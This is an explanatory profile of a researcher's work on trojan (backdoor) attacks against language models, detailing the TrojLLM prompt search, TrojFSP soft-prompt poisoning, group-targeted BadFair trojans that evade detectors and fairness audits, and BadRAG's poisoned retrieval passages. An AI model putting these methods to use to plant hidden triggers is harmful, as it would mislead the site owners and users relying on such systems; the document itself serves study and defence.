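# Jiaqi Xue: career and research on trojan attacks against language models

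## Jiaqi Xue's path to UCF, collaborators and current position

Jiaqi Xue is a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida (UCF) in Orlando who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, defences against them, and computing on encrypted data. Xue's best-known paper is *TrojLLM*, in which Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first trojan attack on language models that the attacker can only query.

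Other researchers still cite both the attacks and the encryption work. Two 2026 papers cite BadRAG, Xue's 2024 preprint on poisoning the document store that a system uses to answer questions. *RADAR* is about defending such systems, and *RAGStress* is a benchmark of how they perform when the store degrades. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites CipherPrune, a 2025 paper on running a language model on a user's text without revealing the text to the model's owner.

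### Basic terms: a review classifier with a trojan

Suppose a website uses a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and an attacker tampers with the system so that every review containing the word "lantern" is labelled positive, however scathing. This hidden behaviour is a *trojan* (many papers say *backdoor*), and "lantern" is its *trigger*. Reviews without the word get their usual labels, so the owner has little reason to look for a problem. A word that works in many different reviews is a *universal trigger*, which saves the attacker from having to find a new word for each review.

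*Poisoning* means planting harmful material in something the system relies on. An attacker with access to the training data could add a few dozen reviews that contain "lantern", all labeled "positive" regardless of their content, and the model would learn to treat the word as praise. Instead of training a model, many websites write a prompt once and send it to a commercial model with each review. Xue and colleagues point out that a fixed prompt is similar to the model's own parameters, so it can also hold a trojan. If the system fetches passages from a document store before it answers, attackers can poison the store too.

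Researchers evaluate such an attack with two numbers. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen result. If the attacker puts "lantern" into 100 negative reviews and the system labels 95 of them positive, the ASR is 95%. *Clean accuracy* (ACC) is the share of inputs without the trigger that the system answers correctly. If it labels 180 of 200 unaltered reviews correctly, the ACC is 90%.

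ASR and ACC need to be considered together. A classifier that labels everything positive has a perfect ASR, but its ACC on an even mix of reviews is only 50%, and the owner would soon notice. If a classifier that nobody has tampered with already mislabels one negative review in ten, an ASR of 10% doesn't indicate an attack. An attack is dangerous when the ASR is high and the ACC stays close to what it was before.

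The attack's difficulty depends on what the attacker can see. *White-box* access includes the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how the output would shift with a small change to each part of the model or its input. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send reviews and read the answers, and has to find a trigger by trial and error. Outsiders have only black-box access to a commercial model such as GPT-4.

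Researchers now plant trojans in systems that can do more harm than mislabelling a film review. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a team from Northeastern University and Microsoft attacked models that write and run code. A trigger anywhere in the material given to the model causes a command chosen by the attacker to run on the user's machine, with success rates of up to 96.2%.

### From Chongqing to Orlando

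Xue earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Chongqing University in China, studying there from September 2018 to June 2022. Xue's first conference paper, on classifying melanoma with neural networks, came out in 2021. Xue's February 2025 CV lists an internship from March to May 2022 at Kuaishou, a Beijing video company, designing recommendation algorithms for a "smart shooting assistant" in its Kwai app. The October 2025 CV does not list this internship.

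Xue began doctoral study at UCF under Qian Lou in January 2023, but the two had already worked together. The *Jiaqi Xue* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists two joint preprints from September and November 2022, one on neural networks that run on encrypted data and the other on trojans in networks that learn from unlabelled examples. Both date from the half-year between Xue's graduation and enrolment, for which neither CV has an entry. Lou was teaching at UCF by that autumn. He lists Xue as a student from spring 2023, with the note "Top GPA" beside the Chongqing degree.

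Xue's later CV adds a master's degree in computer science from UCF, begun at the same time as the doctorate and completed in May 2025.

From May to August 2024, Xue was a research intern at Samsung Research America in Mountain View, California, under Xun Chen. Xue worked on attacks against language models and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which fetch passages from a document store and give them to a language model with the user's question. Xue's earlier CV links the internship to one paper, BadRAG. The preprint, which Chen co-authored, appeared in June 2024.

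Xue's homepage lists teaching assistant positions in Computer Logic and Organization (summer 2023), Advanced Computer Architecture (each fall from 2023 to 2025) and Current Topics in Machine Learning (spring 2024 and 2025). Lou taught the architecture course in fall 2023 and the machine-learning course in spring 2024. Xue also reviews submissions for most of the large machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Xue received a NeurIPS Scholar Award in 2023, when the conference accepted *TrojLLM*, a NeurIPS Top Reviewer Award in 2024, and a scholarship from UCF's Faculty Cluster Initiative in 2025.

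### Co-authors and the Indiana and Samsung links

Lou co-wrote every paper in the table below. According to UCF, he received his master's degree from Indiana University Bloomington in 2019 and his doctorate in 2021. UCF says he was a senior research scientist at Samsung's AI research centre before he came to Florida. Its *Qian Lou* page still listed him as an assistant professor in April 2026.

Lou worked on both of Xue's main subjects before Xue did. Conferences accepted Lou's HEMET and CryptoGRU, on neural networks for encrypted or private data, in 2021. By February 2023 they had also accepted two of his papers on trojan attacks, TrojText on language models and TrojViT on image models. Xue therefore joined a group that already had a line of trojan papers with names starting with "Troj".

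Mengxin Zheng is Xue's most frequent co-author after Lou, on twelve of the fifteen papers. As a doctoral student at Indiana, she was first author of TrojViT, which she wrote with Lou and Lei Jiang. She also gave Indiana as her affiliation in *TrojLLM*. She defended her thesis in December 2023 and joined UCF as an assistant professor in February 2024. UCF's *Mengxin Zheng* page still listed her in that post in July 2026.

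The order of authors reflects Zheng's change of role. Zheng is first author on SSL-Cleanse and TrojFSP, both posted as preprints in 2023. On BadFair, from late 2024, Xue is first and Zheng is last, a position that often goes to a senior researcher in computer science. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) lists all three at UCF.

Jiang belongs to the Indiana side of the network. Besides TrojViT, Jiang wrote Primer, a 2023 paper on running language models over encrypted data, with Zheng and Lou. Four of Xue's papers have Jiang as a co-author: SSL-Cleanse, TrojFSP, TrojFair and CipherPrune. The first three went online before Zheng left Indiana, so their author lists are largely the TrojViT team with Xue added. (The Xiaoqian Jiang on DictPFL, a 2025 paper, is a different person.)

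Several of Xue's collaborators had ties to Samsung. Lou had worked there, and Zheng spent the summer of 2023 as an intern on its Knox security team. *TrojLLM* lists Samsung Research America as the affiliation of two of its seven authors, Ting Hua and Yilin Shen. Chen co-authored the SSL-Cleanse preprint in March 2023, more than a year before supervising Xue, so Xue's internship probably grew out of that existing tie. Their collaboration continued after the summer, since Chen also co-authored Xue's 2026 survey of encrypted computation.

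Several of the other co-authors were fellow students in Lou's group. Yancheng Zhang led CipherPrune, and Mansour Al Ghanim led a 2025 study of text watermarking. Xue was second author on both.

### The papers

Several researchers publish under the name Jiaqi Xue, and the dblp page for the name carries a warning that it is not one person's bibliography. It mixes Xue's papers with work on muscle-signal sensors, speed planning for hybrid cars and hyperspectral imaging. Two melanoma papers are easy to confuse. The 2021 paper is in Xue's CV, but the 2022 paper, on melanoma in hyperspectral images, is by a namesake who publishes with Sen Jia. All the papers below have Lou as a co-author and appear in Xue's CV or on the homepage. The four papers on the *Jiaqi Xue* page of the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, all match this Xue's record.

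Author order also varies between versions. *TrojLLM* first went online as TrojPrompt, with Yepeng Liu as second author instead of Zheng. TrojFair lists Zheng first in the preprint and Xue first in the workshop version. Xue's CV lists Xue as second author of CR-UTP, but the Anthology lists Xue third. The table uses the order in the published version, or in the preprint if there is no published version.

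| Year | Paper | Subject | Venue | Xue's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *TrojLLM* | Trojans in text prompts | NeurIPS | 1st of 7 |
| 2024 | TrojFSP | Trojans in tuned prompts | NAACL (oral) | 2nd of 6 |
| 2024 | CR-UTP | Certified defence against universal triggers | Findings of ACL | 3rd of 6 (equal with Xin Liang) |
| 2024 | SSL-Cleanse | Detecting and removing trojans | ECCV | 2nd of 7 (equal with Zheng) |
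| 2024 | BadRAG | Poisoned document stores | Preprint | 1st of 6 |
| 2024 | BadFair | Trojans aimed at social groups | Findings of EMNLP | 1st of 3 |
| 2024 | TrojFair | Trojans that make a model unfair | Workshop at CCS | 1st of 6 |
| 2024 | CryptoTrain | Training on encrypted data | Workshop at CCS | 1st of 6 |
| 2024 | BoostCom | Faster comparison of encrypted numbers | PACT | 2nd of 5 |
| 2025 | CipherPrune | Private use of language models | ICLR | 2nd of 7 |
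| 2025 | DataSeal | Verifying computation on encrypted data | IEEE S&P | 2nd of 5 |
| 2025 | Watermarking study | Text watermarks across languages | Findings of EMNLP | 2nd of 6 |
| 2025 | DictPFL | Joint training with encrypted gradients | NeurIPS | 1st of 8 |
| 2026 | *RobPI* | Private inference with malicious users | SaTML | 1st of 3 |
| 2026 | Survey of fully homomorphic encryption | What AI computation it can support, and at what cost | PoPETs | 1st of 14 |

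Xue is first author of eight of the fifteen papers. CR-UTP, BadFair and the watermarking study appeared in "Findings", a companion series for papers that a language-processing conference accepts outside its main programme. Xue's homepage lists only the conference for these three, which makes them look like main-programme papers.

Two of the nine papers through 2024 deal with computation on encrypted data, compared with five of the six since then. The other recent paper is the watermarking study.

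### Current position

*RobPI* lists Xue's affiliation as UCF in February 2026, the latest dated evidence of Xue's position. Xue's CV of October 2025 gives the title "Ph.D. candidate" and names Lou as adviser. In May 2026, Xue's homepage described Xue as "a 3rd-year Ph.D. student". That wording is probably left over from 2025, the year in the page's footer, because a student who enrolled in January 2023 would have been in the fourth year by May 2026. Xue had nevertheless added 2026 papers to the page, which mentioned no defence, dissertation or new employer.

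Lou and Zheng have meanwhile taken up other subjects at UCF. *LAMaS* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), signed as the LoopLeap Lab, describes a way to get faster answers from teams of AI agents. Xue is not a co-author.

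## TrojLLM, the 2023 attack through prompts

Most trojan attacks on language models require tampering with the training data or the model's parameters, which customers can't do when a company sells access to its model over the internet. Xue and colleagues designed TrojLLM to attack such models by putting the trojan in the prompt.

They also gave the attacker only 16 labelled examples per class for the search and another 16 per class for checking the result, or 64 reviews in all for the film-review classifier. With only black-box access, the attacker has to search by trial and error. The model's answers must include its probability for each label, because the search depends on small shifts in those probabilities. A service that returns only a label, such as "positive", would give the attacker much less information.

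### The threat model and the change of name

The attacker publishes a prompt that works well and waits for others to use it. Prompts do circulate this way, and the paper's references include PromptBase, a marketplace for them. Suppose the owner of the film-review website finds such a prompt, tests it on some reviews and sees that it labels them accurately. Once the site uses the prompt, the attacker can start posting reviews that contain the trigger.

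The attack works only if the website owner copies the prompt unchanged. This may be the scenario's weakest point, because the example prompts each consist of about four words or word pieces that make no sense together. An owner who expected a readable instruction might be suspicious, though a researcher might not be, since automatic prompt searches often produce such strings.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) released the paper as a preprint in June 2023 under the name *TrojPrompt*, then renamed it *TrojLLM* for publication and changed "pre-trained language models" in the title to "large language models". In the preprint, they tested nine models, all from the BERT, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, and left larger models and tasks other than classification for future work. By the time they presented the paper as a poster at NeurIPS in December 2023, they had added GPT-J, Llama-2, GPT-3,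 GPT-4 and a test on rewriting text in a different style. The publication record of one co-author, Ladislau Bölöni, still has the old title.

### Why searching for everything at once fails

The attacker wants a prompt *p* and a trigger *τ* that together maximise this sum:

Σ R(f(p, x), y) + Σ R(f(p, τ, x), y\*)

Here *f* is the model's output, *x* is an input such as a review, *y* is its correct label and *y\** is the label the attacker wants. *R* is a reward that rises as the model favors the given label more strongly. The left-hand sum, over ordinary inputs, stands for clean accuracy (ACC), and the right-hand sum, over inputs with the trigger added, stands for attack success rate (ASR).

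There are too many combinations of *p* and *τ* to search for both together. The prompts are *discrete*, meaning that they consist of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a four-token prompt and a one-token trigger allow 30,000⁵ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²². Defenders face a similar problem when they look for a hidden trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible *k*-token triggers at about 30,000ᵏ, and note that the discrete input rules out a gradient-based search.

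Raising one half of the sum can also lower the other, as with the classifier that labels everything positive. Xue and colleagues saw this when they fixed a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger and searched only for a prompt. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the attack on RoBERTa-large reached an ASR of 98.1% but an ACC of only 47.3%, slightly worse than chance. The search had probably found a prompt that produced the attacker's label whether or not the trigger was there.

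### The three stages

Ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger, so changing the trigger can't lower the ACC as long as the prompt stays the same. TrojLLM therefore splits the search into three stages.

The attacker first searches for a prompt that makes the target model answer accurately. A small language model, distilGPT-2, generates a prompt one token at a time. The attacker sends it to the target model with the labelled examples and computes a reward from the answers. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, then makes distilGPT-2 more likely to choose the tokens that scored well. The result is a two-token prompt called the *prompt seed*, which is not yet malicious.

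The attacker keeps the seed fixed and searches in the same way for a trigger that pushes many different inputs towards the chosen label. The reward depends on the *distance*, which is the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. It therefore reflects how close a failed trigger came to succeeding, which a count of correct labels would not. TrojLLM multiplies a positive distance by 200 and a negative one by 180. For example, if the trigger leads the model to give the target label a probability of 0.70 and the only other label 0.30, the distance is 0.40 and the reward is 200 × 0.40 = 80. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is 180 × (−0.40) = −72.

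The attacker keeps the seed prompt and adds tokens to it, two in the main experiments, to raise the ASR without losing accuracy. The reward now adds two distances, one for the correct label on an ordinary input and one for the target label on an input with the trigger. One distance can make up for the other, so the method encourages a balance between ACC and ASR but doesn't enforce it. For example, a distance of 0.60 on the ordinary input and −0.10 on the triggered one add up to 0.50, which earns a reward of 100 even though the attack failed.

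Splitting the search also reduces the number of possible combinations to about 1.8 billion. A two-token seed allows 900 million, a one-token trigger 30,000, and two more prompt tokens another 900 million. The reinforcement learning tries only a small fraction of these.

### Results on classification

The published experiments cover five datasets and eight models. SST-2, MR (film reviews) and CR (customer reviews) test sentiment classification, Subj tests whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones, and AG's News tests sorting news stories into four topics. The models, all released between 2018 and 2023, are BERT-large, DeBERTa-large, RoBERTa-large, GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Llama-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Their scores are weak evidence of how later models would behave.

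The authors measured what each part of the method contributes. These are their results for RoBERTa-large:

| Method | SST-2 ACC | SST-2 ASR | AG's News ACC | AG's News ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and trigger searched together | 76.1% | 52.9% | 58.3% | 27.4% |
| Trigger fixed in advance, prompt searched | 47.3% | 98.1% | 26.1% | 93.9% |
| Accurate prompt, then trigger | 91.9% | 93.7% | 80.4% | 94.2% |
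| Full method, with the prompt extended | 93.7% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 98.6% |

The joint search does badly on both measures. SST-2 has two labels and AG's News has four, so the ASRs of 52.9% and 27.4% are close to random guessing. Most of the improvement comes from finding the prompt before the trigger. The pattern is the same on GPT-2-large, where the full method reaches 89.5% ACC and 98.4% ASR on SST-2. For GPT-4, TrojLLM reports 87.9% ACC and 96.8% ASR, so about one ordinary input in eight got the wrong label.

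On the four datasets with short texts, a single token was enough as a trigger. The news stories are about twice as long, with an average of 38 words against 19 to 24, and there a one-token trigger was much weaker. The next table gives the ASR on AG's News, again with RoBERTa-large, for different lengths of trigger and prompt:

| Trigger length | Seed only | One token added to the prompt | Two tokens added to the prompt |
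|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 40.8% | 46.9% | 61.3% |
| 2 tokens | 70.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% |
| 3 tokens | 94.2% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| 4 tokens | 97.3% | 98.0% | 98.8% |

ACC stayed between 80.2% and 82.9% throughout. An attacker can thus use a shorter trigger by lengthening the prompt. With two extra tokens in the prompt, a two-token trigger is as effective as a three-token trigger without them. A shorter trigger helps hide the attack, because readers don't see the prompt but the trigger has to appear in the text.

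The prompts and triggers also worked on models other than the one used in the search. A pair found on RoBERTa-base had an ASR of 98.3% there and 98.7% on the larger RoBERTa-large. A pair found on RoBERTa-large had an ASR of 96.7% there and 91.9% on the smaller RoBERTa-distil. An attacker could therefore search on a small, free model. These models are closely related, though, so the results are weak evidence that a pair found on RoBERTa would work on GPT-4.

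In an appendix, *TrojLLM* compares its SST-2 result with those of four earlier attacks. BToP, which also uses prompts made of words, had an ASR of only 33.4% with 512 examples. Two attacks on *soft prompts*, which are tuned numerical vectors instead of words, did slightly better than *TrojLLM*. BadPrompt reached 97.1% with 32 examples, and PPT reached 100% with 60,613. But an attacker who can only send text to a commercial model cannot insert such vectors. *TrojLLM* nearly matched their scores with less access, so its result is stronger than the ASR alone suggests. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) turned to soft prompts later that year in *TrojFSP*, which reports an ASR above 99%.

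### The style-transfer test

The remaining experiment targeted GPT-2-xl on a task other than classification: rewriting sentences in another style. The dataset paired lines from Shakespeare's plays with modern versions. When the trigger was present, the attacker wanted rewrites that stayed fluent and kept their meaning but lacked the requested style. Automatic scorers rated 1,400 outputs for content, style and fluency.

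| Prompt | Trigger in the input | Content | Style | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 48.1 | 67.2 | 86.9 |
| Clean | Yes | 47.5 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Poisoned | No | 47.4 | 65.5 | 84.6 |
| Poisoned | Yes | 46.9 | 32.5 | 84.8 |

Xue and colleagues describe this as a fall in the style score from 67.2 to 32.5, but that comparison changes both the prompt and the trigger. With the poisoned prompt in place, the trigger alone lowers the score from 65.5 to 32.5. The trigger has almost no effect under the clean prompt, so here the trojan really is in the prompt. The test covers a single task on one fairly small model, and the attack only makes the output worse; it does not make the model write something the attacker has chosen.

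### How much of the attack is in the prompt

The classification results are less clear on this point. On SST-2, RoBERTa-large already had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.7% after the trigger search, when the prompt was still the seed, which the attacker had chosen only for accuracy. Across both models and all five datasets in that comparison, the ASR averages about 93.4% with the seed and 97.5% with the extended prompt. Most of the effect therefore comes from a weakness the model already had, and poisoning the prompt adds about four percentage points.

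Such a trigger is closer to an *adversarial* one, a string that misleads a model nobody has tampered with. Researchers described universal adversarial triggers for language models in 2019, in work that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites. If the trigger works with an unpoisoned prompt, refusing to copy prompts from the internet is not enough to keep a website safe. Poisoning the prompt helps mainly when the trigger has to be short. On AG's News, it raised the ASR of a two-token trigger by 24 points.

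The choice of trigger words raises another doubt, because one reported trigger, "great", is also the label word for the positive class in the three sentiment datasets. The model classifies a review as positive by predicting "great" and as negative by predicting "terrible". If the attack targeted the positive class, the trigger's ordinary meaning may explain part of its success, since adding "great" to a lukewarm review makes it more positive for a human reader too. If it targeted the negative class, the word's meaning worked against the attack, and the result is more impressive. Li and colleagues face the same difficulty in detecting trojans. Their detector has to exclude words strongly associated with the target class, because such words look like triggers even when no trojan is present. Ordinary meaning cannot account for every result, however, since other reported triggers, such as "Join"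 and "Subscribe", have no obvious bearing on whether a film is good.

Xue and colleagues are also inconsistent about which commercial models they attacked. They name GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their abstract but list GPT-3 and GPT-4 in their results tables. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are different generations of OpenAI's models, so the GPT-3 scores do not support a claim about GPT-3.5.

### The proposed defence

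TrojLLM sketches a way to detect a poisoned prompt. The attack adds tokens to a seed prompt that is already accurate, so removing some of those added tokens should do little harm. A clean prompt, according to the paper, loses much of its accuracy when a token is removed. A user could therefore delete tokens and measure the accuracy, and a small drop would suggest that the prompt is poisoned. To disarm a suspicious prompt, the user would keep removing tokens until the accuracy falls sharply.

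They give no measurements for this defence, but their other results allow a partial check. Removing the two added tokens from the AG's News prompt, with a three-token trigger, lowers the ACC from 82.9% to 80.4%. This drop is small, as the detection method predicts, but the ASR only falls from 98.6% to 94.2%, so trimming would have exposed this prompt without stopping the attack. Trimming would have worked better against a two-token trigger, where the ASR falls from 94.4% to 70.3%.

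The test could also raise false alarms. People tend to write prompts in full sentences, with words such as "please" that make little difference to the answer. Those prompts might also still work after losing a few tokens, and the test would then flag them as poisoned. A collection of ordinary prompts would be needed to measure how often this happens. In their argument about clean prompts, the authors seem to have short, optimised ones in mind.

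The TrojLLM paper also suggests fine-pruning, which removes parts of a network that ordinary inputs rarely use, and distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one. Neither obviously suits this attack, because the trojan is in the prompt and both methods change the model, which customers of a commercial service cannot do. Xue later co-wrote CR-UTP, a defence against universal triggers.

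### The authors' view of the risk and the surveys of 2025

In their societal impact statement, Xue and colleagues say that the findings reveal possible weaknesses in language models used in healthcare, finance and other high-stakes fields. They hope the work will alert system administrators, developers and policymakers, and that understanding the attack will lead to better defences. This is the usual argument for publishing an attack, and it would be stronger if the paper had developed its defence. The experiments, which use reviews, news stories and Shakespeare, show that the method works on text classifiers in general. They do not show what it would do in a hospital or a bank, where other checks might catch a wrong label.

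Two 2025 surveys describe the attack without retesting it, and they classify it differently. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, place it among training-phase attacks, in a group defined by access to the training data. This is hard to reconcile with their description of it as a black-box method. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, class it as an inference-phase attack, which takes place when the model is already in use and its parameters are fixed. Their label fits better, because *TrojLLM* trains only the attacker's prompt generator and does not change the target model.

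The survey by Zhou and colleagues is less reliable on the details. Its overview table lists fine-pruning and distillation as "known defenses" against *TrojLLM*, although *TrojLLM* only suggests them. The table also records no baseline for the attack, although *TrojLLM*'s published appendix compares it with four earlier methods. The survey's general criticism is more useful. It argues that most trojan research stays with tasks like classification and neglects text generation and planning by AI agents. This applies to *TrojLLM* as well, since the style-transfer test is its only experiment on generated text.

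## Attacks of 2024 on tuned prompts, social groups and document stores

The trojan in *TrojLLM* is in a prompt made of words, which a careful user could read. In the attacks that followed, Xue and co-authors put the harmful material in places few users would look: a prompt made of numbers, a training dataset, and the documents a system retrieves before it answers.

### TrojFSP: trojans in tuned prompts

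The vectors of a soft prompt go in front of the user's text. Training adjusts only these vectors, which takes far fewer resources than retraining a large model. In TrojFSP's scenario, the film-review website sends a small set of labelled reviews to a service provider and gets back a soft prompt for an openly available model. The provider is the attacker. It controls the prompt and can see the model's parameters but doesn't change them, so inspecting the model would not reveal the attack. The prompt labels ordinary reviews about as well as one from an honest provider would.

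The trigger is a sentence structure instead of a word. The attacker uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite a review in a fixed grammatical pattern, which leaves no out-of-place words for a filter to detect.

Zheng and colleagues allow the attacker only 16 training examples per class and identify three reasons why this makes it hard to plant a trojan without losing accuracy.

One is imbalance. To plant the trojan, the attacker rewrites some negative reviews in the trigger pattern and labels them positive. With eight such reviews, the prompt trains on 24 "positive" examples and 16 negative ones, and it starts to favour "positive" for ordinary reviews too. Poisoning fewer reviews doesn't help, because at a tenth of them the ASR is only 35%. TrojFSP instead gives less weight to the genuine examples of the target class. If *α* is the share of the other classes' examples that the attacker poisons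 and *n* is the number of classes, the weight *β* satisfies:

β + α(n − 1) = 1

With two classes and *α* = ½, *β* is also ½. The 16 genuine positive reviews then count as eight, and the eight poisoned ones bring the total back to 16.

The prompt also overfits, memorising its few examples instead of learning a general rule. When Zheng and colleagues trained all 20 vectors of a prompt, the error measure was 50% to 85% higher on new reviews than on the training reviews. TrojFSP therefore changes only the vector that matters least to ordinary accuracy.

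The last difficulty concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. After simple training, the model gives the poisoned prompt about as much attention in ordinary reviews as in those with the trigger. Too much attention in ordinary reviews lowers the ACC, and too little in reviews with the trigger lowers the ASR. TrojFSP adds a term to the training objective that penalises attention to the poisoned vector when the trigger is absent and rewards it when the trigger is present.

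These are the results for RoBERTa-large on SST-2, where a clean prompt reaches 78.1% accuracy. Each row adds one step to the row above:

| Method | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning | 56.5% | 94.1% |
| Balanced classes | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| Only one vector changed | 75.1% | 93.5% |
| Attention term added | 77.5% | 99.3% |

Simple poisoning costs more than 21 points of accuracy, which the website would notice. The full method costs 0.6 points.

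Across five datasets and three models, the attack success rate ranges from 97.3% to 99.9%. It matches the abstract's "over 99%" in only six of the fifteen combinations. Accuracy falls by at most 1.7 points on RoBERTa-large and T5-base, and by 1.6 to 3.1 points on GPT-J, the largest of the three models.

The clean prompts are rather poor. With RoBERTa-large on SST-2, *TrojLLM*'s word prompts reached 93.7%, also with 16 training examples per class. On SST-5, which has five classes, the tuned prompts are right only about a third of the time. A customer might reject such a prompt even if it held no trojan. But more data would help both the customer and the attacker. With 128 examples per class, the ACC rises to 82.0% and the ASR to 99.9%.

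Zheng and colleagues tested a defence that deletes the prompt vectors that seem least important. It cut the ASR from 99.3% to 40.9% on RoBERTa-large and from 99.6% to 53.1% on T5-base, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successes may be ordinary mistakes, since the trimmed RoBERTa prompt also mislabels about a quarter of ordinary reviews. The defence also depends on the user already suspecting the prompt.

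### TrojFair and BadFair: errors for one group

TrojFSP's trigger works on anyone's review. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) and *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) describe trojans meant to make a model err for one social group while leaving others mostly unaffected. TrojFair attacks image classifiers and BadFair attacks text classifiers, but their methods are nearly the same.

In BadFair, the attacker controls part of the training data, for example by tampering with a public dataset that others download. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim will train and has no influence over the training itself. The resulting model looks accurate and fair in tests. BadFair's main example is a filter for toxic comments. If a toxic comment about Jewish people contains the trigger, the filter lets it through as harmless. It still blocks most toxic comments about other groups, even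 when they contain the trigger.

#### Why fairness audits miss the trojan

An ordinary fairness audit compares a model's results for different groups on test data. These data don't contain the trigger, so the audit measures only the behaviour that the attacker has left intact. On Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, the gap in accuracy between the two groups was 2.67 points for a clean RoBERTa model and 3.15 points for one with the trojan. Any audit would catch SBPA, an earlier attack that changes a group's labels without using a trigger, because it opened a gap of 75.8 points and cut overall accuracy from 89.3% to 71.2%.

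One of the audit measures, statistical parity difference, did rise somewhat, from 14.3 to 18.5 points. This is the gap between groups in how often the model gives them a particular label. An auditor without a clean copy of the model for comparison would have trouble concluding anything from the higher figure.

Programs that look for trojans did little better. Xue and colleagues tested two detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, on 50 clean models and 50 with the BadFair trojan. PICCOLO caught six of the trojans and DBS caught nine, for overall accuracies of 54% and 58%, when guessing would give 50%. Both caught at least 49 out of 50 ordinary trojans triggered by a word. These detectors try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for words that push a whole class of inputs towards one label, but BadFair's trigger does this for only part of the class.

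A version of PICCOLO that searched each group separately was right about 14 of 20 models. To use it, a defender has to guess which characteristic the attacker chose, such as religion or gender.

#### Separating the groups

When only the target group's examples were poisoned in BadFair's test on Jigsaw, the model learned the trigger and ignored the group, so the ASR was 97.6% for the target group and 97.4% for everyone else. The attacker therefore also adds the trigger to other groups' examples but keeps their correct labels, which teaches the model that the trigger matters only for the target group. This cut the ASR for the others to 24.4%, but it also cut the target group's to 79.5%. Choosing better trigger words with the help of a stand-in model brought the ASR to 91.1% for the target group and 21.8% for the others.

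The next table gives results on all six datasets. The ranges span results from two image models for TrojFair and three language models, including Llama-3-8B, for BadFair.

| Attack and dataset | Target group | Attacker's label | ASR, target group | ASR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojFair, ISIC (skin images) | Patients under 20 | A type of skin cancer | 88.8–88.9% | 3.6–4.3% |
| TrojFair, Fitzpatrick17k (skin images) | Patients with dark skin | Malignant | 92.5–93.6% | 12.4–14.2% |
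| TrojFair, FairFace (faces) | Women | Aged 0–9 | 97.1–97.6% | 13.5–22.1% |
| BadFair, Jigsaw (comments) | Jewish people | Not toxic | 91.1–95.6% | 19.7–22.0% |
| BadFair, Twitter-EEC (sentiment) | Women | Negative | 78.4–84.1% | 24.3–27.1% |
| BadFair, AG's News (topics) | Stories about Asia | Sports | 94.7–95.5% | 9.2–13.6% |

The trojan lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most 1.1 points in TrojFair and 2.6 points in BadFair.

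Some of these results are weaker evidence about social groups than the titles suggest. BadFair separates the groups most sharply on AG's News, where the "group" is any story containing a term from a list. The list includes Asian countries and leaders, but also "G20 Summit" and "Red Square". A model can identify such a topic by its vocabulary, which is probably easier than recognising a group of people. On ISIC, the clean models already had an accuracy gap of about 13 points between age groups. TrojFair left that gap roughly unchanged, so a strict audit might have rejected the model for reasons unrelated to the trojan.

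BadFair's main Jigsaw results come from adding the trigger to 15% of the training data, or about 27,000 comments, which is a lot for an attacker who is assumed to control only a small portion. An attacker with limited access could still plant a working trojan, but it would be much less selective. With 1% of the data, or about 1,800 comments, the ASR was still 82.2% for the target group but rose to 42.3% for the others.

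### BadRAG: poisoned document stores

The attacks described so far require a victim to adopt the attacker's prompt or train on the attacker's data. In June 2024, around the start of Xue's Samsung internship, *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that requires only a few passages in the document store. The attack changes neither the retriever, which picks the passages, nor the language model, which writes the answer. Many stores draw on public sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where anyone can post.

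The trigger is a topic, such as the Republican Party, which the attacker represents by a set of related keywords. Users who ask about that topic get either a refusal or a fluent but slanted answer, while questions about anything else get normal answers.

#### The contrastive objective

A retriever turns each question and each passage into a vector and fetches the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The attacker wants a passage that is similar to questions on the chosen topic and dissimilar to all others. Contrastive learning normally trains a model to pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart. BadRAG keeps the model fixed and applies the same idea to the passage, by minimising this quantity, averaged over many questions *q*:

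L = −log [ exp(s(q ⊕ τ, p)) / ( exp(s(q ⊕ τ, p)) + Σᵢ exp(s(qᵢ, p)) ) ]

Here *p* is the poisoned passage, *q* ⊕ *τ* is a question with a trigger keyword added, the *qᵢ* are ordinary questions and *s* is the retriever's similarity score. With only one ordinary question, a passage that scores 3 with the triggered question and 0 with the ordinary one gives a fraction of about 0.95 and an *L* of about 0.05. If it scores 3 with both, the fraction is 0.5 and *L* rises to 0.69. *L* therefore penalizes a passage that matches every question, which distinguishes BadRAG from earlier attacks whose passages were retrieved whatever the user asked.

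#### Retrieval results

Xue and colleagues tested ten poisoned passages on three question-answering datasets. The table shows how often the top result for a triggered question was a poisoned passage:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| ANCE | 61.6% | 16.3% | 63.9% |
| DPR | 13.9% | 22.8% | 21.6% |

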